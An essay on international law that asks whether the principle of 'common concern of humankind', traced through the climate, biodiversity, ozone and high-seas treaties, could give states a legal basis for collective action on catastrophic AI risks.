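# Common concern of humankind as a legal basis for collective action on catastrophic AI risks

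## What is a common concern of humankind, and why ask whether AI is one?

A common concern of humankind is a problem that states have recognised as a matter for all of them, because it may affect everyone and no state can solve it alone. The standard example is climate change, which the UN General Assembly called a common concern in 1988 and states described the same way in the preamble of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Older texts use "mankind" and some lawyers write "humanity", with the same meaning. A group of international lawyers around Thomas Cottier, of the University of Bern, wants to turn the label into a legal principle that gives states definite duties. *Sovereignty Strikes Back* (Ahmad and Bogdanova, 2025), by two of his former doctoral students, gives the most recent account of that project.

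Officials have begun to speak of advanced AI in similar terms. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that he shared the fear of an existential threat to humanity, according to Politis' *UN Rights Chief Warns Advanced AI Could Threaten Humanity*, and he called for agreed red lines. Suppose that a company trains a system that its own engineers cannot control, or one that could help a small group build a pathogen, and that the government of the country where it works does nothing. The harm could reach every other state, but those states may have no legal rule to invoke against that government, because international law binds states mainly by their own consent. As Ahmad and Bogdanova explain, duties to cooperate exist only in particular fields, where states have agreed to them or where they exist under customary law, and no state is entitled to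 another's help with a shared problem.

Cottier (2021) explains in *The Principle of Common Concern of Humankind* why consent is hard to get. States cooperate well when each gets something back from the other, as when two countries cut tariffs on each other's goods. But a country that cuts its carbon emissions pays for the cuts itself and shares the benefit with everyone, including countries that did nothing, so each has a reason to wait for the rest. Economists call this a collective action problem. A government that slowed its own AI developers would face much the same problem, and would also worry that a rival's developers might use the time to get ahead. Cottier names cyberspace, information technology and big data among the fields that nation states can no longer regulate within their own borders, and to which lawyers might extend the principle.

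### Where the rules come from

The usual starting point for identifying the sources of international law is Article 38(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. Shaw's textbook *International Law* describes it as the most authoritative statement of those sources. Article 38(1) lists treaties, custom and general principles of law, with court decisions and scholars' writings as aids for identifying the rules.

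A treaty binds only the states that join it. The Moon Agreement of 1979, for example, declares the moon and its resources the common heritage of humankind, but the United States, Russia and China, the most important states in space, never ratified it and so are not bound by it. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if the leading AI powers did not join.

Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that states generally follow and accept as law. A customary rule binds even states that never signed a treaty, except those that persistently objected while the rule was forming. One such rule goes back to a dispute over a smelter in Canada whose fumes damaged land in the United States. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Today custom requires every state to ensure that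 activities under its control do not damage the environment beyond its borders.

General principles of law are the least settled of the sources. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, adopted conclusions about them in 2026. Under its drafting committee's text, *General principles of law* (2025), such a principle exists only if the community of nations recognises it. It may come from national legal systems, as does the rule that a party may not reopen a case that a court has finally decided. It may also form within the international legal system, but some governments are uneasy about this second category. In a statement on the draft, the UAE Mission to the UN objected that the Commission's test makes the category hard to distinguish from custom, even though custom requires proof of two clear elements and the new category does not.

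The objection matters for common concern because states have often proclaimed the principle but seldom acted on it. That makes it a weak candidate for customary law, so its supporters will naturally look to general principles. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) have already made an argument of this type about AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They hold that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it already obliges states to regulate AI that might pose an existential risk.

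The words "common concern" appear mostly in preambles and UN resolutions, which Article 38 does not list. A preamble opens a treaty and helps courts interpret the articles that follow, but it normally creates no duties. Cottier writes that the sentence on common concern in the climate convention's preamble might seem only to state the obvious, since a changing climate affects everyone in some way. He adds that states also acknowledged in it that humans had helped cause the change and so bore a responsibility.

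General Assembly resolutions are recommendations for most purposes, but they can also be evidence of what states accept as law or a first step towards a treaty. For example, in 1970 the Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of humankind. That declaration did not bind states as a treaty would, but in 1982 they wrote the same principle into an article of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

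Even where a state has a duty, other states do not always have the right to complain when it breaks that duty. Most international duties run between pairs of states, so if one country violates a trade agreement with another, only its partner may object. A state owes an obligation erga omnes ("towards all") to the international community as a whole, so any state may invoke a breach. The International Court of Justice drew this distinction in 1970 in *Barcelona Traction*, a case between Belgium and Spain, and gave the prohibition of genocide as an example of an obligation owed to all. An obligation erga omnes partes is owed to all parties to a treaty, and any of them may invoke a breach. The Gambia relied on one when it sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over the treatment of the Rohingya. The Gambia had not itself been injured, but in 2022 the court let the case go ahead.

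These two kinds of obligation differ more in practice than their definitions suggest. Starrenburg (2024), in *Striking a balance between local and global interests*, points out that the court had so far accepted lawsuits by uninjured states only on the basis of treaties. It had affirmed several obligations erga omnes outside treaties, but had never expressly allowed an uninjured state to sue over one. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the court added duties that protect the climate system to these obligations.

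Scholars often link common concern with obligations erga omnes, and the two are easy to confuse. Calling AI a common concern identifies a problem but does not by itself create a duty. "Erga omnes" describes to whom a state owes a duty that already exists. If states had a duty to restrain dangerous AI developers and owed it erga omnes, any state could object to a breach without showing that the AI system had harmed it.

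### Areas, heritage and concerns

Lawyers had two older ways of treating something as common to all states, and common concern is easiest to understand beside them.

The shared area is the simpler of the two. No state may claim the high seas as territory, for example, and ships of every state may sail and fish there. These rules began as rules of access, and they leave each state largely free to take what it can.

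Common heritage was a response to that freedom. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, brought the idea to prominence in 1967, when deep seabed mining seemed near and only a few rich countries had the means to do it. Under the regime, as Starrenburg describes it, nobody may appropriate the area or its resources, states may use it only for peaceful purposes and must preserve it for later generations, an international body manages it, and all states share the benefits. For the seabed, that body is the International Seabed Authority, which grants the rights to explore and mine.

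Benefit sharing caused the most disagreement. Developing countries saw it as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor. Industrialised countries resisted, and most of them joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea only after a 1994 agreement rewrote the seabed rules. Attempts to extend common heritage to biodiversity, the atmosphere and other matters failed, and from the 1990s treaty drafters turned to common concern instead.

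The newer term, common concern, requires less of states. Cottier, Aerni and colleagues (2014) define each word in *The Principle of Common Concern and Climate Change*. "Common" means that the matter reaches beyond any one state, and "concern" means an unresolved problem that states are called upon to address. The label therefore usually applies to a problem rather than a place or a resource. Starrenburg cites the American lawyer Dinah Shelton, who notes that the climate and biodiversity treaties describe climate change and the conservation of living resources as common concerns, not the climate or biological diversity itself. The label gives no one a share in a state's resources, so Brazil or Indonesia, for example, keeps sovereignty over its forests even when they matter to the whole world.

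Two agreements about crops show the change from "heritage" to "concern". In 1983, an international undertaking described plant genetic resources, the seeds and plant material from which breeders develop new varieties, as a heritage of mankind that should be available without restriction. The preamble of the 2001 treaty on the same subject calls them a common concern of all countries, because all countries depend heavily on plant genetic resources that originated elsewhere. Unusually, the treaty applies this term to the resources themselves, but it did not make them common property. It set up an open exchange for 64 crops and forages and left most others under the sovereignty of the states that hold them.

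Once a matter is a common concern, a state can no longer argue that it is nobody else's business. Duncan French, whom Starrenburg quotes, thinks that states chose the term because it did not threaten them with direct interference, but that it still ends the pretence of an exclusively domestic domain. This effect is modest compared with that of common heritage, but it is the part that matters for AI. Companies train advanced AI systems in data centres on national territory, with private money and under national law. There is no unclaimed area to manage, and a rule against appropriation would first require taking the systems from their owners. A doctrine that applies within borders and leaves ownership alone at least fits these conditions.

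A common concern is also different from a public good, a term from economics for something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and that nobody can be prevented from enjoying. In a statement included in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, scientists from East and West ask for AI safety to be recognized as a global public good. Cottier and colleagues observe that people often confuse the two terms. They say that climate change is the common concern and action to prevent it is the public good, while the climate itself is not a good that anyone consumes. By the same reasoning, the danger of an AI catastrophe would be the common concern and its prevention the public good. The economic term helps explain why states provide too little prevention, but it has no legal consequences of its own.

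### The danger and the measures in question

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Governments variously call it "existential", "frontier" or "catastrophic" risk, but ICT4Peace finds that these terms describe much the same worries across jurisdictions: automated cyberattacks, AI in nuclear warning systems, and help with biological or chemical weapons. A statement by scientists in Noema adds the loss of human control. The term excludes biased hiring software and lost jobs, however serious they are. This distinction matters legally because a problem that each state can handle within its own territory needs no common action.

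Collective measures are steps that states take jointly, or that one state takes in the common interest, to prevent or stop such a danger. The mildest is shared monitoring, for example through an international scientific panel like the one the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence proposed. States could also set common danger thresholds, meaning capabilities or kinds of behaviour at which every government would have to step in. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no one may cross.

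Licensing would reach further into national policy. A developer would need a permit, on terms agreed between states, before it trained or released a system above a threshold. A pause would stop some training until certain conditions were met. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, want the International Law Commission to draft a treaty for an AI safety agency modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The most far-reaching measures would target states that refuse to take part, for example by banning sales of advanced chips to them or imposing financial sanctions.

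Most action on catastrophic AI risks needs no new legal principle. A state may license AI companies on its own territory, and willing states may sign any treaty they agree on. States need a legal basis when they want to claim that an unwilling state must join in, or to act against it in ways that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending trade rights they had promised it.

Whether common concern could supply that basis depends on three questions. The first is whether the principle is law. States have put the words into several treaties, but Brunnée (2007), in *Common Areas, Common Heritage, and Common Concern*, found that the idea had influenced treaty regimes more than custom, and Ahmad and Bogdanova present their own version as a proposal. The second is whether AI falls under it. Cottier suggests reserving the label for problems likely to damage peace, stability and welfare across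 the world. States have not adopted this test, and the AI danger would still have to be shown to meet it. The third is what the principle would require. Cottier's followers answer that states must cooperate, act at home and, where others refuse, respond on their own. But Cottier and colleagues concede that recognising a common concern does not by itself oblige anyone to act on it, so declaring catastrophic AI risk a common concern would not, without more, give states new duties to each other.

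## How was the principle used to protect the atmosphere?

Climate change is the longest-running test of the principle. Nearly every government has accepted that climate change is a common concern of humankind, and lawyers have argued for more than thirty years about what follows from that. If calling a problem a common concern can lead states to act together, the effect should be easiest to find in their response to climate change.

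### From heritage to concern

The phrase "common concern" began as a compromise. In 1988 Malta, whose ambassador had introduced the common heritage principle to the UN 21 years earlier, asked the General Assembly to treat the climate as part of the common heritage of mankind. The timing was poor because the United States and other industrialised countries were refusing to join the Convention on the Law of the Sea over its seabed rules, which were based on the same principle. Applying it to the climate might have given other states a say over how these countries used coal and oil. The principle also suited the climate badly, since nobody was proposing to extract resources from it and share the proceeds.

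In resolution 43/53 of 6 December 1988, the Assembly welcomed Malta's initiative but recognised climate change only as a "common concern of mankind". According to the International Law Commission's *Protection of the atmosphere* (2021), this was the first appearance of the expression. The Assembly's reason was that the climate is an essential condition for life on Earth. Its wording also shifted the focus from the climate itself to a change in the climate.

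The resolution was not legally binding, but it had practical results. The Assembly endorsed the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which still assesses the science of climate change for governments, and asked for recommendations on what a climate convention might contain. In 1990 it opened negotiations on a convention.

That December a group of legal experts met in Malta, at the invitation of the UN Environment Programme, to work out what the new phrase meant in law. They met again in 1991 and concluded that it still had "no legal consequences in terms of rights and duties". The International Law Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3508th meeting* (2021) shows that Sir Michael Wood, a British member, quoted this finding against the phrase thirty years later. The finding was rather dated by then, because the experts had examined the phrase before states put it into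 any climate treaty. But the states that negotiated those treaties did not give the phrase legal consequences, though they could have.

States included the phrase "common concern of humankind" in the first paragraph of the preamble to the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Article 3 lists the principles that should guide the parties, including equity, precaution and sustainable development, but not common concern. The convention also contained few obligations that a state could clearly break. Industrialised countries accepted only the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, states agreed on binding targets for those countries but left the phrase out.

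States used the principle again in the eleventh paragraph of the preamble to the 2015 Paris Agreement. They acknowledged that climate change is a common concern of humankind and said, in the same sentence, that parties should respect, promote and consider their human rights obligations when they act on it. The sentence covers how states carry out climate measures but not how much each state must do.

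The eleventh paragraph of the Paris Agreement's preamble created no duty in 2015, but it has since acquired one practical use, as part of a reporting duty. Article 6 of the agreement allows a country to pay for emission cuts in another country and count them towards its own target. Under rules that the parties adopted in Glasgow in 2021, a country that takes part must report how each arrangement will reflect the eleventh paragraph. The government mainly has to report on the treatment of people whom a project affects, and does not have to explain what a common concern requires of it.

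### The dispute in the International Law Commission

The most thorough debate about the phrase "common concern of humankind" took place in the International Law Commission, whose members serve as individual experts rather than government delegates. The original plan, from 2011, was for the Commission to draft articles that states could turn into a framework convention on the atmosphere, comparable to the Convention on the Law of the Sea.

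By the time the Commission took up the topic in 2013, its members had agreed on much narrower terms. They would write only guidelines, stay out of ongoing negotiations on climate, ozone and air pollution, and add no rules to existing treaties. They would also leave aside questions such as liability and the precautionary principle. Charles Jalloh, who joined the Commission later, called this understanding "a type of self-inflicted wound".

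The Commission appointed Shinya Murase, a Japanese lawyer, as special rapporteur, the member who researches a topic and drafts the text. In 2015 he proposed draft guideline 3, which called the degradation of atmospheric conditions a common concern of humankind. States had previously used the term in two ways. For biodiversity, they had applied it to the task of conservation, but in the climate convention they had applied it to the deterioration itself. Murase deliberately followed the climate convention's more passive wording because he thought his colleagues would find it easier to accept.

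According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 3244th meeting* (2015), he said that the principle "supplemented the creation of" two general obligations, to protect the atmosphere and to cooperate for that purpose. He did not claim that the principle itself created substantive obligations to protect the atmosphere. He set out the two obligations in draft guidelines 4 and 5 and described the duty to protect as an obligation erga omnes. He added that this would not entitle any state to bring a case before a court, which in his view would require a multilateral treaty.

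According to the International Law Commission's *3249th meeting* (2015), Huang Huikang, the Chinese member, attacked this construction by asking how a common concern could create two general obligations of states but no specific substantive ones. Murase's best answer would have been that the duties come from elsewhere, chiefly the case law on environmental harm across borders, and that common concern explains why all states share an interest in them. But then the duties would exist without the label of common concern. Maurice Kamto of Cameroon came close to saying so. He found no basis in existing law for the part of guideline 3 about common concern and wanted it in a preamble, but he accepted that international courts had already recognised a general obligation to protect the atmosphere as part of the global environment.

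Huang also complained that the term was too broad, since it could apply to anything from terrorism to climate change. He cited the Trail Smelter case, a dispute over fumes from a Canadian smelter, to question whether pollution that crosses a border is a concern of all humankind. Mathias Forteau of France similarly worried that the guideline might cover isolated cases of local pollution. Anyone who proposes the label for AI will meet the same objection and will have to say which AI dangers it covers and which it leaves to individual states.

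Some members were more worried that the phrase would have too broad a legal effect. At an earlier meeting of the International Law Commission, one of them wanted to establish the principle's implications before recognising it, though he was partly reassured that Murase had rejected some academics' expansive readings. Another Commission record shows that a different member accepted the phrase but wanted it to apply to the protection of the atmosphere instead of its degradation.

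The worry had some basis in what the phrase's supporters said. Murase (2016), in *Third report on the protection of the atmosphere*, cites Chris Maina Peter of Tanzania, who reasoned that once states agreed that the atmosphere was a matter of common concern, all of them were obliged to protect it. Murase also reports that the Federated States of Micronesia, whose islands are exposed to rising seas, wanted a statement that imposed obligations erga omnes (owed to all states). A government that opposed such duties could see that if it accepted the phrase in a preamble, others might later argue that the phrase implied a duty, and then that it owed this duty to every other state.

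The Commission removed draft guideline 3 in 2015 and moved its content to the preamble. Its drafting committee also changed the wording to "pressing concern of the international community as a whole". This phrase came from the Commission's own criteria for choosing topics and had no history in environmental law.

Governments at first mostly accepted the change. Murase lists the Nordic countries, Singapore, Israel, China, Japan, Sri Lanka, Poland, South Korea and France as agreeing with it in November 2015, and only Micronesia, Germany and Portugal as preferring the original. The Nordic countries, however, later wrote that they had noted the new wording with regret in their previous comments.

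A month after that debate, states adopted the Paris Agreement with "common concern of humankind" in its preamble. This was awkward for the Commission, where someone had suggested in May that the international community had abandoned the expression after 1992. *Fourth report on the protection of the atmosphere* (Murase, 2017) appears to show, in its summary of the 2016 debate, that Poland wanted the commentary to cite the Paris preamble and to treat outdoor air quality as a common concern too. The Commission nevertheless kept "pressing concern" in the draft it adopted in 2018 and sent to governments for comment.

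By January 2020 the International Law Commission had received written replies from 14 governments, one of them on behalf of the five Nordic countries, and from two international organisations. *Protection of the atmosphere* (2020) collects these replies. Antigua and Barbuda, the Nordic countries, the Netherlands, Portugal and the European Union all asked for the phrase "common concern". Germany thought the phrase "may" be justified. Japan had accepted the substitute wording in 2015 but now asked the Commission to reconsider it in light of the Paris Agreement.

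Their reasons varied. The European Union regarded "common concern" as the established term. The Netherlands called it an integral part of international environmental law and found the fear of its legal consequences unconvincing. Portugal preferred it to "pressing concern" because it was a normative statement rather than only a factual one. The Nordic countries conceded that its legal implications were unclear and suggested that the Commission clarify them in its commentary. None of these comments on the preamble specified a duty that would follow from the phrase.

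The United Kingdom questioned whether the Commission was the right forum for the guidelines. The United States feared that they would complicate environmental negotiations, and wanted a working group to decide whether the project was worth finishing. It also objected that a document called "guidelines" should not say that states "have the obligation" to do things.

When the Commission returned to the text in April 2021, Murase proposed restoring the phrase. He said that every state that had addressed the matter in its comments on the 2018 draft preferred it. Claudio Grossman of Chile agreed, because he thought climate change was inseparable from atmospheric pollution and degradation, and that it was inconsistent to call only climate change a common concern. Wood replied that the Commission had dropped the phrase to avoid unintended legal consequences, and that Murase was reopening a settled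 compromise. If the phrase was restored, Wood wanted the commentary to state very clearly that it had no legal implications.

The Commission restored the phrase and met most of Wood's condition. In the final preamble, it considers that atmospheric pollution and atmospheric degradation "are a common concern of humankind". In the commentary, it explains that the expression "identifies a problem that requires cooperation from the entire international community", but that including it "does not create, as such, rights and obligations", and in particular "does not entail erga omnes obligations in the context of the draft guidelines".

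The words "as such" in that passage leave open that a treaty or a customary rule may attach duties to a common concern. "In the context of the draft guidelines" limits the point about erga omnes to this one document, so the passage does not contradict the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change. The Commission also acknowledged that scholars disagree about the scope, content and consequences of the concept, and it was working under the 2013 understanding, which ruled out adding new principles to existing treaties. The commentary is therefore good evidence that the phrase creates no duties by itself, but weaker evidence about what legal effect it could have when combined with other rules.

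Between its 2018 and 2021 drafts, the International Law Commission replaced "pressing concern" with "common concern" in the preamble, but this did not change any state's duties. In the 2018 text, given in the Commission's *Protection of the atmosphere*, guideline 3 obliges states to protect the atmosphere by exercising due diligence, which means they must take suitable measures but need not guarantee the result. Guideline 4 obliges them to assess the environmental impact of harmful projects, and guideline 8 obliges them to cooperate "as appropriate". The Commission kept all three obligations in the same words in 2021.

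### What the label achieved

The climate treaties have brought states together. The framework convention has 198 parties, including the European Union, and the Paris Agreement has 194. Governments meet every year, report their emissions and set national targets. The phrase "common concern" probably helped at the start, in 1988, when it let the UN General Assembly put the climate on its agenda without first settling questions of ownership or control.

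Emissions have nevertheless kept rising. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimates that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose from about 22.5 billion tonnes in 1992 to about 38 billion in 2025, an increase of more than two thirds. But the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if states carry out their current pledges, down from the 3 to 3.5°C projected when they adopted the Paris Agreement. National policies and cheaper solar panels and batteries account for part of that improvement, and it would be hard to trace any of it to the words "common concern" in a treaty preamble.

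The common concern label has not kept states in the treaties either. The United States acknowledged in 1992 that climate change was a common concern of humankind, but this did not oblige it to stay. It left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, and President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the framework convention the same month. That withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States remains a party until at least January 2027. It would be the first country to leave the convention.

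The treaties on the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, are a useful comparison because neither rests on the principle of common concern. States agreed on the Vienna Convention in 1985 and its Montreal Protocol in 1987, before the Assembly had used the words "common concern" about the climate. The protocol set deadlines for states to cut their production and use of the chemicals that destroy ozone, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The parties brought the deadlines forward as the science became clearer. Industrialised countries had to stop producing these chemicals for most uses by 1996, and developing countries, with financial help from a special fund, by 2010.

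The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. A country that refused to join could therefore no longer expect to supply the world market while others paid for the phase-out. Scott Barrett (2003), an economist, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that these trade restrictions were essential to the protocol's success, because once enough countries had joined, the rest were better off joining too.

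All 198 parties to the Vienna Convention have also joined the protocol. The climate convention has as many members, but the protocol's results are much better. The parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. In their 2022 assessment, the protocol's scientific advisers expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

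Ozone depletion was easier to address than climate change, however. A small number of companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and substitutes soon became available. Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, points out that the United States expected to gain from cutting these chemicals even if it acted alone, but its government did not see the Kyoto Protocol as worth the cost. Fossil fuels are used throughout the economy. Forteau likewise warned in the Commission that virtually all human activities on land pollute the atmosphere, so a blanket ban would be very different from rules for the high seas or rivers.

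Binding targets alone would not have closed the gap either. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for industrialised countries but did not restrict trade with countries that had not joined. The United States never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target.

The ozone treaties show that states can act together effectively against a global danger without declaring it a common concern. In the climate treaties, nearly all states made that declaration but left the main decisions about emissions to each government. This contrast does not show that the declaration held back action on the climate, or that rules like those for chlorofluorocarbons would have worked for coal and oil. An AI treaty with deadlines and limits on trade with non-parties would not need the declaration, which on its own would give states very little to enforce.

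### Would common heritage have done better?

Some critics think the Assembly made a mistake in 1988 when it turned down Malta's first idea. Murase reported that a few members of the Commission thought common concern too weak for a problem as important as the atmosphere and preferred common heritage. The Portuguese lawyer Paulo Magalhães has campaigned for states to recognise a stable climate as the common heritage of humankind. In his view, present law deals with damage to the climate but gives the climate itself no legal status, so no one manages it on behalf of all and states get no credit for benefiting it. Portugal's 2021 climate law made this recognition an aim of the country's foreign policy.

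The Netherlands rightly complained that the Commission's draft guidelines were extremely vague about the atmosphere's status under international law, and asked whether it differed from that of the high seas or international rivers. The principle of common concern does not answer that question, though common heritage would at least offer an answer.

Murase replied by reminding the Commission that common heritage had failed to gain wide acceptance among states for the moon, plant genetic resources, the climate and biodiversity. This is a strong argument about political feasibility, but it does not show that common heritage would have protected the climate less well if states had agreed to it.

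A climate authority with powers like those of the International Seabed Authority would also have faced a practical difficulty, because it would have had to use them on power stations, farms and cars inside every country. Governments that would not accept binding emission targets from a treaty would have had even less reason to accept them from such a body.

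## What happened when it was proposed for biodiversity, the oceans and other problems?

Biodiversity raised the question of control within borders more sharply than the climate did, because greenhouse gases leave the country that emits them and a forest does not. The forest's species may matter to medicine or farming everywhere, but one government decides whether the forest can be cut down. AI companies and their data centres are in much the same position, so the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity is the closest precedent for applying common concern to AI.

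### Biodiversity

Government experts started work on the Convention on Biological Diversity in Geneva in November 1988, about three weeks before the UN General Assembly called climate change a common concern. Lothian (2021), in *Forget Me Not*, traces the choice of words through the reports of their meetings. The delegates strongly resisted describing biodiversity as a common resource of mankind. Some thought that calling it a common heritage would oblige them to share the benefits of exploiting it. Others feared for their permanent sovereignty over natural resources, the right of each state to decide how to use the resources in its territory. By July 1990 most delegates preferred to speak of a common interest or a common concern, and states affirmed in the final preamble that the conservation of biological diversity is a common concern of humankind.

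The next paragraph of the preamble reaffirms states' sovereign rights over their own biological resources. The articles repeat the principle of sovereignty but don't mention common concern. Article 3 lets each state exploit its resources according to its own environmental policies, provided it does not damage the environment beyond its borders, and Article 15 lets national governments decide who gets access to genetic resources.

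The Convention on Biological Diversity requires parties to act within their own countries by drawing up national strategies, setting up protected areas and monitoring biodiversity. But they must do most of this only "as far as possible and as appropriate", and the same words qualify their duty to cooperate. This wording would make it hard to prove that a government had broken these obligations.

Benefit sharing also returned in another form. One of the convention's three objectives is the fair sharing of benefits from genetic resources, but a company that wants to use a plant negotiates with the country that supplies it. The delegates who had refused to share with all of humankind could accept this because it left the supplying country in control of the deal.

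The convention had 196 parties by 2021, but not the United States, which signed in 1993 and has never ratified it. The United States objected to the articles on finance, technology and intellectual property, and the statement in the preamble did not overcome those objections.

In 2022, the convention's parties repeated the label in the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, a set of goals and targets. They recognised, in words that Ahmad and Bogdanova quote, that "reversing the loss of biological diversity, for the benefit of all living beings" is a common concern of humankind. This goes a little further than the 1992 text, because the parties admitted that conservation has been failing and named beneficiaries other than humans. In the same passage, however, they said that the principles of the 1992 Rio Declaration should guide the work, and one of those principles is the sovereign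 right of states to exploit their own resources. The framework is a decision of the parties, not a treaty, and each government chooses its own national targets. The parties as a whole had fully met none of the 20 previous targets, which ran to 2020.

The biodiversity precedent is less encouraging for AI because partial compliance may not be enough. A country that protects its forests saves many of the species in them whatever its neighbours do, so partial compliance still has lasting benefits. But if a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, careful regulation in most countries would lower the risk but could not make up for one government that did nothing. A duty to act "as far as possible and as appropriate" would suit that situation badly.

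### The high seas

In June 2023, states adopted an agreement to protect marine life in the high seas and the deep seabed, widely called the High Seas Treaty. These areas cover about 64 per cent of the ocean's surface. States left the principle of common concern out of the agreement, even though applying it to the protection of these areas would not have threatened anyone's territory.

Their main legal dispute was over marine genetic resources, material from organisms such as deep-sea sponges and microbes that might lead to new medicines. The Convention on the Law of the Sea does not mention them. The United States, Japan and Russia argued that the freedom of the high seas applied, so anyone could collect them. Supporters of this view relied on Article 133 of the convention, which defines the resources of the deep seabed as minerals. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries,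 and China replied that Article 136 makes both the seabed and its resources common heritage, and that this includes the organisms living there.

In UN talks on a treaty to protect marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members are governments and conservation groups, proposed common concern as a compromise. IISD's *2nd Session of the BBNJ Preparatory Committee* (2016), a record by an institute that follows UN negotiations, shows that IUCN linked the principle to public data, legal certainty and help for poorer countries with marine research. In the same debate, Russia refused to accept common heritage in the treaty. IDDRI, a French policy institute, reported IUCN's idea as a possible middle path. High Seas Alliance's *Ten governance principles for an international legally binding instrument on marine biodiversity*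 contains a similar proposal from campaign groups, which called conservation "the common concern and shared responsibility of all States".

Lothian feared that the quarrel between common heritage and freedom of the seas could wreck the negotiations, and urged delegates to go back to common concern as a compromise. In the version she suggested, the international community would have a right, in the form of a legitimate interest in the genetic resources, and a duty to help protect them. Researchers would put their samples and data into open collections after an embargo period in which they could publish their results and apply for patents.

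According to Lothian, the principle of common concern had attracted little discussion since IUCN first raised it, and the November 2019 draft of the treaty on marine biodiversity omitted it. Badoz, Brown and other IUCN experts then asked for one sentence in the preamble, in *International legally binding instrument under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2020). It would have called the conservation of marine biodiversity a common concern and recalled states' existing duty under the Convention to protect the marine environment. They did not ask for common concern to be added to Article 5, which listed the treaty's principles.

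IUCN (2022) did ask for that, and listed common concern among the most important principles for Article 5. According to IISD (2022), when delegates debated the article that August, one country grouping and four regional groups wanted it to include common heritage, while one regional group and some other delegations did not.

The delegates eventually included both sides' principles in Article 7, the final text's list of principles. One is common heritage, which the 134 members of the Group of 77 supported, according to SPREP, the environment programme of the Pacific islands. The other is the freedom of marine scientific research "together with other freedoms of the high seas". Carbon Brief's *What does the ‘High Seas Treaty’ mean for climate change and biodiversity?* also reports that both principles survived. Article 7(b) refers to common heritage as set out in the Convention on the Law of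 the Sea, so a government can still argue that the principle covers only minerals.

Ahmad and Bogdanova attribute the result to the treaty's close connection with the Convention on the Law of the Sea and its common heritage rules. That explains why the treaty includes common heritage but not why it omits common concern, since the delegates were willing to list conflicting principles. More likely, neither side needed the compromise. In 1990 many developing countries wanted to keep their own forests out of common ownership. On the high seas they had no sovereignty to lose and stood to gain a share of the benefits, so they held out for common heritage.

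Ahmad and Bogdanova also see the attempt as evidence of growing interest in the principle among states and others. This seems to overstate states' interest, because the proposals on record came mainly from IUCN and campaigners. Li and Xing's *A critical appraisal of the BBNJ agreement* (2024) criticises the omission because warming, acidification and plastic pollution cross borders. But states agreed on practical duties without the label. They must assess the environmental impact of certain activities, give notice before collecting genetic material, and share benefits from it. They can also set up protected areas together.

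The treaty had 75 parties by October 2025, according to the Australian university UNSW (2025). The United Nations gives 17 January 2026 as the date of its entry into force and January 2027 as the date of the first meeting of its parties. The UN has already begun to circulate advance notices of the collection of genetic material.

The Institute of International Law, a private body of senior international lawyers, has since described still stronger duties for the same areas, appealing to the "common interest" of humankind without mentioning common concern. Its resolution *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) says that states must assess the risk of serious harm to these areas, notify all other states of it and consult them, and that they owe these duties erga omnes. The resolution does not bind states, though the Institute presents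 it as a statement of general international law.

In *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, an interim report for the same project, Brunnée and Schrijver (2023) deliberately limited their work to areas outside national jurisdiction. They excluded natural resources inside a state's territory, even forests that absorb carbon for the whole planet, and noted that states had "consistently resisted" attempts to treat such resources as legally common.

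### Looser wordings

"Common concern" can also have its ordinary English meaning. In 1949 the United States and Costa Rica set up a commission for the Pacific tuna fishery because the fish had become "of common concern", meaning mainly that both countries' fleets wanted to catch them. Several later treaties use the phrase almost as loosely.

The preamble of the 1994 desertification convention refers to the international community's urgent concern about desertification and drought. In the 2013 Minamata Convention, states recognised mercury as "a chemical of global concern", partly because it travels long distances through the air. Neither phrase is the principle of common concern, but the Minamata Convention is much stricter than the treaties that do contain the principle. Its parties may not open new mercury mines, had until 2020 to stop making and trading many products that contain mercury,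 and may export mercury only with the importing country's written consent.

The 2001 treaty on crop genetic resources and the 2003 UNESCO convention on intangible cultural heritage both use variants of "common concern of humankind" in their preambles. The treaty refers to a "common concern of all countries", and the convention to a "common concern to safeguard" heritage that includes songs, crafts and festivals. Nobody expects the loss of a festival to cause a catastrophe, so states have evidently not reserved the phrase for grave dangers.

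Advocates of common concern could use one provision of the UNESCO convention. In Article 19 the parties recognise that safeguarding this heritage is of general interest to humanity, "and to that end undertake to cooperate". The states derived a duty from a shared interest and included it in an article of the treaty. But they made the duty subject to their own legislation and customs, and they wrote "general interest" rather than "common concern".

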